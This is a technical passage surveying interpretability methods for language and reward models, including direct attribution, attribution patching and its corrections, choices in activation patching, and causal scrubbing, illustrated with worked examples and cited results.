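Even with the scale frozen, direct attribution measures only what a component writes along $\tilde w$ at the last token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP\** that a component at any earlier position has a direct effect of zero by definition. In a reward model, direct attribution therefore misses nearly all the processing of the response. As in the example of the arithmetic mistake, the credit for detecting an error goes to the later components that use the detection to change the score.

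Direct attribution can also credit a component for output that later components erase. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. To track whether an output $b$ was still present in the stream $a$, they used the projection ratio

$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

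which is 1 when the whole output is present and 0 when none of it is. For one attention head in the first layer, L0H2, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention, then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90% of L0H2's output.

Janiak and colleagues tested whether these six heads were responding to L0H2. They removed L0H2's output from the input that the heads copy from, leaving the rest of the stream unchanged, and the ratio stayed at 0.91. They also found the erasure in the attributions when they computed each head's contribution to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens, across 30 text samples. For each point that L0H2 appeared to contribute, the part of the six heads' output that depended on L0H2 subtracted about 0.6 points on average.

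They then wrote four prompts on which L0H2 seemed important. One described something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicted "bottom". Direct attribution gave L0H2 a sizeable share of the lead of "bottom" over "top". They then replaced the head's input with unrelated text in 300 trials per prompt, but its attribution hardly changed. The same replacement greatly changed the attributions of the four other heads they tested.

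Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. Their test measured the head's attribution rather than the model's logits, so it supports the narrower claim that L0H2 pushes towards "bottom" regardless of the text. The push therefore can't reflect an understanding of the cupboard, but part of it might still remain after the erasure and reach the output.

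A constant push like this would largely cancel out of a reward model's preference gap, because both responses would have it. Erasure would still mislead an auditor if the erased output differed between the two responses. The component that writes the output and the one that erases it would both get large attributions, with opposite signs. But removing the writer would also remove most of the eraser's contribution, so the score would barely change.

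The same pattern is a reason for caution with Bhattacharyya and Wein's results. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 favoured "unable" regardless of the right answer. Bhattacharyya and Wein interpret this as a bias in those layers, but the attributions would look the same if the layers produced a constant output that later layers erase.

### Attribution patching

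Attribution patching is meant to include the paths that direct attribution leaves out. Let $a$ be a component's output on the preferred response and $a'$ its output on the other, with $\delta = a' - a$. Treat the score as a function of this one output and hold the rest of the input fixed. Activation patching measures $r(a + \delta) - r(a)$. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates it as

$$r(a + \delta) - r(a) \approx \delta \cdot \frac{\partial r}{\partial a}.$$

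One forward pass on each response gives $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives the gradients. Each pair therefore takes three passes, regardless of the number of components.

With the final scale frozen, the gradient for an output at the last token has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial a} = \frac{\tilde w}{s} + (\text{effects through later components}).$$

Direct attribution keeps only $\tilde w / s$. No components follow the last MLP, so the two methods agree there apart from sign and any difference in scale between the responses. For the first MLP, the gradient also includes paths through all the later components. Attribution patching therefore estimates the total effect, even though the researcher never intervenes on the model.

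### Where the estimate fails

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but replacing an activation is usually a large change, so estimates based on gradients can be wrong. Attention is especially prone to this error because attention weights come from a softmax, which is almost flat when one position already receives nearly all the weight. If only one attention score varies, the softmax reduces to a logistic curve. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. Lowering the score by 8 cuts the weight by 0.88, to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02. When Kramár and colleagues compared the estimated and exact ranks of components in Pythia-12B, many of the important components that attribution patching missed were attention queries and keys (the vectors that determine the weights).

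Estimates also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects cancel, as they do when later components erase its output. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.05, ten times too small.

Kramár and colleagues worry more about such misses than about false alarms, because researchers normally check the highest-ranked components with exact patching. This reveals inflated estimates, but researchers don't check components with estimates near zero.

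The final normalisation causes a further problem when a replacement changes most of the stream. Take $\tilde w = (10, 0)$ again, with $s$ equal to the vector's length, and replace a stream of $(5, 0)$ with $(0, 5)$. The score falls from 10 to 0. But the gradient at $(5, 0)$ is zero, because lengthening the vector doesn't change its direction and a tiny sideways step doesn't change the score to first order, so the estimated effect is also zero. With $s$ frozen at 5, the gradient is $(2, 0)$ and the estimate is −10, which matches the actual change.

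Researchers had expected normalisation to be a major source of error. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) described it as an obstacle to both direct attribution and attribution patching. But when Baroni and colleagues applied attribution patching to the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small, removing the changing scale did not reduce the error. They used 480 prompts from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For example, the model reads that Michael and Jessica went to a bar and Michael gave a drink to someone, and it must answer "Jessica". At least on this task, other nonlinearities must account for most of the error.

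Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source by writing out the next term of the expansion:

$$r(a+\delta) - r(a) = \delta \cdot \frac{\partial r}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the output with respect to $a$. They found that the curvature of the whole later network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function, with almost no correlation between the two. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. So a researcher can't judge from a component alone whether its estimate is safe.

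### Repairs and how well they match exact patching

Kramár and colleagues' AtP\* changes two steps of attribution patching. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for later computation, so it doesn't take a gradient through the flat part of the softmax. It also blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, computes an estimate for each blocked layer, and averages the estimates' absolute values. When an indirect effect cancels a direct one, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect reveals the direct one.

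On Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, AtP\* found the most important neurons and attention components with fewer exact checks than plain attribution patching. Most of the gain for attention came from recomputing the attention weights. Blocking layers recovered a few badly underestimated neurons on single prompts but helped less when results were averaged over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues compared rankings and how much computation the search took, but didn't report how closely the estimated effect sizes matched exact patching.

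*Integrated gradients* takes the gradient at several points between $a$ and $a'$ and averages them:

$$r(a+\delta) - r(a) = \int_0^1 \delta \cdot \frac{\partial r}{\partial a}\Big|_{a + t\delta}\, dt.$$

This is exact with infinitely many points. Zhang and Wang compared it with their own correction, which either adds the term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, which requires one more backward pass, or splits the change into several steps and corrects each. They used attention heads as components, activations from an altered prompt as replacements, and the log-probability of the correct next token as the output. They altered the prompts by swapping names in the IOI task and by replacing one token with a random one in factual recall. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

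| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

Zhang and Wang estimated that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on the larger models. The repairs work well on some tasks, but on factual recall even the best of them left errors between 32% and 64%, depending on the model. Something besides curvature probably contributes to the error. On Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten points and 18.8% with about forty, although more points should have brought it towards zero. A numerical problem, or a mismatch between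 what the gradient and the exact patch change, could keep the error from falling.

The errors affect rankings less than these percentages suggest. Rankings from attribution patching and exact patching showed moderate to good agreement, with a Kendall coefficient (a rank correlation based on the share of pairs in the same order) between 0.35 and 0.72. Attribution patching can still badly misplace individual heads. In GPT-2, it ranked a head that helps detect repeated names 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th. The second-order correction moved the head up to 12th.

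Another repair, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), changes the gradient itself. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through a network under rules designed to preserve its total. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes RelP as attribution patching with an unchanged forward pass and a modified backward pass. The backward pass treats attention weights and normalisation scales as constants, simplifies the activation functions, and halves the gradient where two signals multiply. RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

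Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching (RelP) on 100 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts in eight models, using the logit difference between the two names as the output. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. A few very large effects can dominate a Pearson correlation, so 0.956 doesn't guarantee a similar rank correlation. Because RelP holds attention weights constant, it also leaves out a component's effect on where later heads attend.

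Some modified gradients make component estimates worse. Zhang and Wang found that GIM, which was designed to score connections between components, was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, keep the ordinary gradient and use exact patches to estimate its typical error. On a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimate for every component that isn't patched exactly. It uses the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact patches per layer, the method had 17% to 26% less error than spending the same time only on exact patches of the components with the largest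 estimates. The sample must be representative, because accuracy fell in eight of nine settings when they took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead.

Errors also recur across prompts, though less reliably. In two Qwen models, corrections learned on some factual prompts cut the error in average effects on other factual prompts by 75% to 79%. On the IOI task, the same procedure raised the error by 52% in one of the two models.

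For the 64 attention and MLP components of a model like Skywork, exact patching is practical on a few pairs, and Kramár and colleagues recommend it for whole layers, where they expect gradients to be less reliable. Attribution patching would be useful for covering all of Nadaf's roughly 695 pairs, but the modules Nadaf lists include only direct attribution and exact patching. RelP is a natural candidate for adding it, because RelP was tested on whole attention and MLP outputs. The pairs Nadaf has already patched exactly could provide a first check on its accuracy.

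## Activation patching and the choices that change its result

Attribution patching and its corrected versions are meant to approximate exact activation patching, which some researchers call interchange intervention, causal tracing or resample ablation. But the result of exact patching depends on several choices that careful researchers could make differently.

### The procedure

Patching needs two inputs and a number $m$ that summarises the output. The clean input $x$ produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input $x'$ does not. For a reward model, $x$ could be the preferred response, $x'$ the rejected one, and $m$ the score.

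1. Run the model on $x$ and record $m(x)$.
2. Run the model on $x'$ and store every component's output at every token position.
3. Run the model on $x$ again. At component $c$, overwrite the output with the stored value from $x'$, then let all later components compute as usual.
4. Record the new value, $m(x; c \leftarrow x')$, and subtract it from $m(x)$ to get the effect of $c$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component, patching one at a time.

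*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in". A researcher stores the MLP outputs from "The Louvre is in", inserts them one at a time into the Colosseum run, and measures how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. If a patch moves the answer towards Paris, that MLP's output carried information about the landmark.

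The choice of $x'$ determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate information about language instead. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, used three corrupted versions of "The number of a's in apple is", changing the word, the letter or both. A component with the same output on both inputs shows no effect, even if the model depends heavily on it. Ordinary preference pairs are hard to interpret because the two responses can differ in correctness, length, tone and formatting at once, and the effect of a patch reflects some mixture of these differences.

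Many studies divide a patch's effect by the difference between the outputs of the two unpatched runs, so that 1 means the patch closes the whole gap and 0 means it does nothing. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) does this for a model that, like a reward model, outputs a single number. The division can't change how components rank on one pair of inputs, but it can change their ranking when a researcher averages over pairs. Suppose components A and B have effects of 5 and 1 on a pair with a gap of 10, and effects of 0 and 0.1 on a pair with a gap of 0.1. The average raw effects are 2.5 and 0.55, so A leads. After normalisation the averages are 0.25 and 0.55, and B leads because of the pair on which the model's unpatched outputs barely differed.

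### Noising and denoising

The steps above describe *noising*, which puts a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. *Denoising* puts a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the two methods can give opposite results.

Take a reward model with three components that each output 1 on the preferred response and 0 on the other. A and B both detect that an answer is correct, and C detects that it is polite. Suppose that either detection of correctness is enough:

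$$r = 6\max(A, B) + 2C.$$

The preferred response scores 8 and the other scores 0. Noising A alone changes nothing, because B still outputs 1. Denoising A alone restores all six points for correctness. If the model instead requires both detections, $\max$ becomes $\min$, so noising A alone removes all six points and denoising A alone restores none.

| Component | Either suffices, noising | Either suffices, denoising | Both needed, noising | Both needed, denoising |
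|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

C has the same value in every column because its contribution simply adds to the rest, but it ranks first in two columns and last in the other two. So there is no single "patching ranking" to compare with a readout, even after a researcher has fixed the inputs, components and metric.

Both patterns occur in real transformers. Heimersheim and Nanda mention backup attention heads, which take over when another head fails, as a case where either path suffices. When a head depends on an earlier head, both are needed.

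They also describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and makes "Prize" more likely. With random words as the corrupted input, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the effects of the earlier components. In a chain like this, denoising favours late components. A denoising ranking of a reward model's components might therefore agree more closely with direct attribution than a noising ranking does. Nadaf's library offers both directions, but the reported comparison used only noising.

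### What to put in the component's place

The replacement can also come from sources other than a matched input. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation with its value on a randomly chosen input. Suppose a component outputs the same vector on every input, and later layers rely on that vector. Zero ablation could ruin the network's output, which would show that the network needs the vector. Mean and resample ablation would change nothing, because the replacement would equal the original, and this would show that the component carries no information about the input.

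Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. *Deletion* removes information that later components need. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, so that later components respond as if to a different input or enter a state that never arose in training. They argue that only deletion should count towards a component's importance. To reduce spoofing they propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces the output with the constant that does the least harm:

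$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; c \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's ordinary prediction and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated prediction departs from it. No replacement chosen independently of the input can achieve a lower loss than the best constant, because a random replacement's loss is an average of the losses from many constants, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

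They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task and this loss. The reference was counterfactual patching, which takes replacement values from a prompt with different names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
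| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as replacement with the fitted constant. Both remove all information about the input, so the excess must come from spoofing. The correlation of 0.590 shows that two interventions can disagree even on the same components of the same model, so when a readout disagrees with an ablation, part of the gap may come from the replacement value.

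The table doesn't prove that optimal ablation is the most accurate method, because counterfactual patching can spoof too. Optimal ablation also requires fitting a constant for every component and task. This would be manageable for a model like Skywork, with its 64 components. The squared change in the score would be a natural loss.

Early work on factual recall corrupted the input by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the words that name the subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping the subject for another with the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL, and restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect of restoring these outputs had a clear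 peak around layer 16, which had suggested that the model recalls facts there. The peak was hardly visible with swapped subjects, and across window sizes it was two to five times higher with noise.

The type of corruption also changed which attention heads looked important for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time, at all positions, and averaged over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the metric, swapping names detected three of the four heads known to steer the model away from the repeated name, while adding noise detected two. Noise detected one of the two main heads that spot repeated names, and swapping detected neither. Noise gave a negative score to another head that spots repeated names, although it helps the model on ordinary prompts. Zhang and Nanda suspect that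 noise breaks the model's normal mechanism, but they call their evidence tentative. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave sharper peaks than noise.

They recommended swaps, and Heimersheim and Nanda agreed a year later. Li and Janson's results support using a matched input rather than zeros, but practice still varies. To study tasks such as finding antonyms, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) inserted a head's mean activation over clean prompts into a corrupted run and measured the probability of the right answer.

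### How to measure the change

Probability is a poor scale for comparing components because the same change in logit difference can change the probability by very different amounts. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the first from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016. Two components that each add 2 to the logit difference can therefore differ by a factor of 24 in their effect on probability, depending on the logit difference in the unpatched run.

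Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In a denoising experiment, the correct answer often starts out unlikely. At a logit difference of −4, its probability is 0.018, so raising the logit difference by 2 adds 0.10 to the probability, but lowering it by 2 subtracts less than 0.02. Consistent with this, when Zhang and Nanda swapped names on the IOI task, they detected both heads known to oppose the correct name using logit difference, but only one using probability.

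Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics and trusting logit difference most when the metrics disagree. Logit difference is nearly linear in the residual stream and cancels anything that raises both answers' logits equally. Accuracy is worse than probability for exploration because it stays the same until a patch changes the top answer. KL divergence reflects every change in the output distribution, including changes unrelated to the task.

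The logit difference between two tokens is less suitable when an answer is longer than one token. For numbers read from bar charts, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) summed the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each candidate answer and compared the totals. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that token-level metrics are often too narrow for behaviours such as instruction following, where no single word shows whether the model complied.

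Reward models largely avoid these problems. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the preference gap is the log-odds that a person picks the preferred response, so it corresponds to a logit difference. The score of a single response is less useful because it includes effects that would cancel in the gap. If a component adds two points to every response, zeroing it on the preferred response lowers that score by two points, even though the component contributes nothing to the gap. A researcher can avoid this by ablating the component on both responses and measuring the change in the gap.

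### Which token positions to patch

A patch can overwrite a component's output at one token position or at all of them. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so two runs are identical up to the first token where their inputs differ. Patching the shared prompt in a preference pair therefore changes nothing, and any effect comes from positions in the response.

The choice of positions to patch limits which components can show an effect. In the earlier arithmetic example, attention in layer 9 might detect the mistake halfway through the response, and patching that layer only at the last token would miss this. For the last MLP, only the final token matters, because no later component uses its output at any other position.

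Most patching studies of language models use prompts that align token for token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) tested how models recover from damaged prompts, but limited its patching to prompts with replaced or misspelled words. Deleting or inserting words changes the number of tokens, so some positions have no counterpart to patch from. The study also excluded misspelled prompts whose token count had changed.

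Pairs of natural responses rarely meet this standard. For example, "Yes, Paris is the capital" and "Paris is the capital, yes" contain the same words, but the first position holds "Yes" in one and "Paris" in the other. If a researcher patches the first MLP there, later layers receive the MLP's output for "Paris" together with the embedding of "Yes". Later positions have the same kind of mismatch, and the score may change a lot even though the two answers are equally good.

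Early components are especially likely to have large effects of this kind. Zhang and Nanda discounted the first few layers in their GPT-2 XL results because the first MLP strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task. An early MLP's large effect on two misaligned responses may therefore reflect general disruption more than preference.

Differences in length between the two responses cause a further problem. Suppose the patched response has 80 tokens and the source has 50, and the researcher copies the first 50 positions, as Nadaf's code does. The last 30 positions keep their own values, including the final position, which the reward head reads. Patching the last MLP then has exactly zero effect, however much that MLP contributes to the score. If the lengths are reversed, the last token of the shorter response receives an output computed partway through the longer one.

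Researchers could write pairs of responses that have equal length and differ in only a few words, but the responses would be less natural. They could also patch only the last token of one response, using the last token of the other. This gives each patched vector a counterpart but leaves out the earlier positions. Constants such as the mean or the optimal value need no counterpart, which Li and Janson present as an advantage of their method. However, constants measure what the model loses without the component, not which difference between the two responses affects the component.

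### Activations the model never produces

Even when the tokens line up, patching creates a mixture of activations that may never occur in an ordinary run. If a component's output was $a$ and the patch inserts $a'$, the residual stream changes from $h$ to $h - a + a'$. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate the problem with activations that fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the disc's edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. They also tested three methods in real models: adding a difference of means, substituting an autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. In each case, the changed activations lay further from the natural ones than natural samples lay from each other.

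A departure is harmless if it adds a vector $v$ that doesn't change the output of the later computation $\psi$, so that $\psi(h + v) = \psi(h)$ for every relevant $h$. It becomes harmful when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but influences the output after the patch.

Grant and colleagues construct a small example. A network adds up three units,

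$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A positive total means class A. Natural inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The intervention adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B input.

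| Input | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the vector makes the network classify both class B inputs as class A. But for the first input, the entire effect comes from $u_3$, which is zero on every natural input. The result shows that adding the vector is enough to control the output, but not how the network normally recognises class A.

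It was unclear how often real interventions depend on hidden pathways until Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. They replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer with its value from a matched prompt, and counted a patch as successful if the model switched to the other prompt's answer. They then restricted later MLP neurons to the ranges seen in natural runs with that answer, which should shrink the model's margin in favour of the answer if the patch's success depended on abnormal activity. Across subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender and IOI, no successful full patch lost more than a typical natural margin.

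That is encouraging for ordinary patching, with some limits. Liu and Chen also planted hidden pathways in the models to see what their test could detect. It caught 80% to 94% of the false successes when individual neurons left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. The test also covered only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss pathways through attention.

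The result may not extend to Nadaf's patches either. Liu and Chen inserted a complete stream vector at one position in closely matched prompts, whereas Nadaf replaced one component's output across many misaligned positions. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that a patched run's output typically falls between those of the two unpatched runs. Nadaf's largest effect on the helpfulness pair, about 30 points, was nearly five times the average preference gap in that category. Unless that pair had an unusually large gap, the patched score fell far outside the range between the two responses' unpatched scores, as one would expect if the patch had disrupted the model.

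Nadaf's library includes a check for this problem, which flags a patch when its Mahalanobis distance (a distance that accounts for how natural activations vary) is large. Liu and Chen's results suggest that the check is unreliable. They tested whether the same distance could identify successes that came from a planted pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of pathway. Simpler distances often did worse than chance, because the false successes lay closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

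### Patching a single direction

Researchers often want to locate a concept more precisely than in a whole component, so they patch only one direction within it. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the activation $h$ becomes

$$h + \big(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h\big)\,v,$$

where $h'$ comes from the other input. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction whose patching produces the desired answer.

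Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a direction can succeed without being part of the model's normal mechanism. Their toy network copies its input $x$ to the output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The input affects the output only through $h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second has a connection but is always zero. Patching from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching $h_3$ would give the same output, but here $h_3$ hasn't changed. The patch used the variation in the first unit to make the second unit nonzero, which changed the output.

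They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They patched the hidden neurons of the MLP in layer 8, at the last token, between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. Their metric was the percentage fall in the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. Patching all the neurons gave −8%, meaning the logit difference rose slightly. Patching a single direction found by DAS gave 46.7%. Part of that direction is mapped to zero by the MLP's output matrix, so it can't affect anything by itself. When they removed this part, the figure fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream after the same layer, removing the corresponding part only lowered the figure from 140.7% to 127.5%.

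In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that Makelov and colleagues' test would also reject the correct direction in the toy network, $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and in their calculation, patching from input 5 into input 1 along this vector gives an output of only 1.8.

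That calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues instead rescale the remaining part to length 1 and patch along it. The hidden vector then becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the correct direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because its remaining part points the same way. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, and the toy example doesn't settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden units would make their misleading direction the faithful one.

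The evidence from GPT-2 matters more. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They add that a percentage fall in logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% although the model's behaviour is the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect is still substantial, because several components share the signal and three such contributions would reliably change the answer. The two groups agree on the measurements, since Wu and colleagues also got about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream.

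Liu and Chen's later experiments give each side some support. When they planted pathways detectable in individual neurons and then trained DAS on the gender task, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly from those pathways. An optimiser will evidently use a shortcut if one exists. But in unmodified Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, when they barred it from using its usual direction and the main axis of variation. They found no abnormal neuron activity behind these successes, which suggests that the model spreads the signal over many directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 such successes on subject–verb agreement seemed to depend on neurons outside their normal ranges.

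Nadaf patched whole components, which avoids this problem because it involves no search for a direction. The problem would return if an auditor trained a "length direction" inside a reward model and took a successful patch as proof that the model uses that direction.

### What a patching number supports

A patching result describes the effect of one change, made on particular inputs with particular replacement values. Inserting the outputs of Skywork's first MLP from one worse answer into one better answer greatly changed the score. This doesn't establish that the MLP detects helpfulness, or that it would rank first on another pair, with a mean replacement, or under denoising.

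*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends backing up a patching result with ablations, new prompts and control patches from unrelated states. An especially informative control here would be to patch the first MLP with its outputs from an equally good answer to the same prompt. If the score again changed by about 30 points, the original effect would mostly reflect disruption. If the score hardly changed, the case that the MLP carries information about the preference would be much stronger.

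## Causal scrubbing: testing a whole explanation

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method that scores a whole explanation, whereas activation patching scores individual components. The user states which parts of a network carry which information. In a single run, the method then replaces every activation that could change without hurting performance if the explanation were true. If the explanation is correct, the network's performance should stay the same.

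Causal scrubbing therefore doesn't produce a ranking to compare with those from direct attribution and patching. It can reproduce an ordinary ablation, since "this component doesn't matter" is a small explanation. It can also test claims that a ranking can't express, such as "these two components measure length, and nothing else affects the score".

### The procedure

The user draws two graphs. One shows the model's own computation, with components as nodes. The other shows the supposed algorithm, with nodes such as "length of the response", and each of these nodes has a counterpart in the model. Any part of the model without a counterpart is supposedly irrelevant. The test then runs as follows:

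1. Pick a reference input $x$ at random from a dataset.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. Where a node supposedly carries some feature of $x$, pick a random input with the same value of that feature and use it to compute the node's activation.
3. Repeat step 2 for the inputs to that node, and so on back to the tokens.
4. Wherever a node also receives supposedly irrelevant activations, take those from a random input.
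5. Compute the output from this mixture and score it against the label of $x$. Average over many reference inputs.

Every route through the model gets its own inputs, so a single run can combine dozens of them. Redwood Research then rescaled the average loss:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

The baseline is the loss when the relevant information is missing altogether. A result of 100% means the scrubbed model does as well as the intact one, and 0% means it only matches the baseline. The figure can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true share.

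### A length hypothesis in a reward model

Suppose an auditor suspects that a reward model's score depends only on response length, through two components, A and B, that write directly to the reward head. To scrub this hypothesis, the auditor recomputes each response's score using activations from three other responses. A's output at the last token comes from a random response of the same length, B's from another response of that length, and everything else in the final residual stream from a third response of any length. All three can answer different prompts from the original because, under the hypothesis, only length matters.

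Now suppose the auditor is half right. A adds 2 points to long responses and 0 to short ones, but B adds 2 points to correct responses and 0 to wrong ones. The other components always add the same amount. Each preference pair has one long and one short response, and the preferred response is always the correct one. The auditor measures the average preference gap instead of a loss. The baseline gap is 0, since two random responses have the same score on average.

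| Share of pairs where the preferred response is longer | Average gap, intact | Average gap, scrubbed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Three quarters | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Half | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The same false hypothesis scores anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the dataset. When the longer response is always correct, choosing replacements by length also preserves correctness, so the test can't detect the mistake about B. The true hypothesis, that A tracks length and B tracks correctness, would recover 100% in every row. An auditor should therefore run this test on pairs where length doesn't predict which response people prefer.

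A high score on such pairs would show that the model's average preference persists when A and B keep only their information about length. A low score would mean that the hypothesis leaves out something important. The omission could be another component, another feature that A or B carries, or an interaction that requires both outputs to come from the same response. To find out which, the auditor could relax one claim at a time, for example by leaving B's output unchanged.

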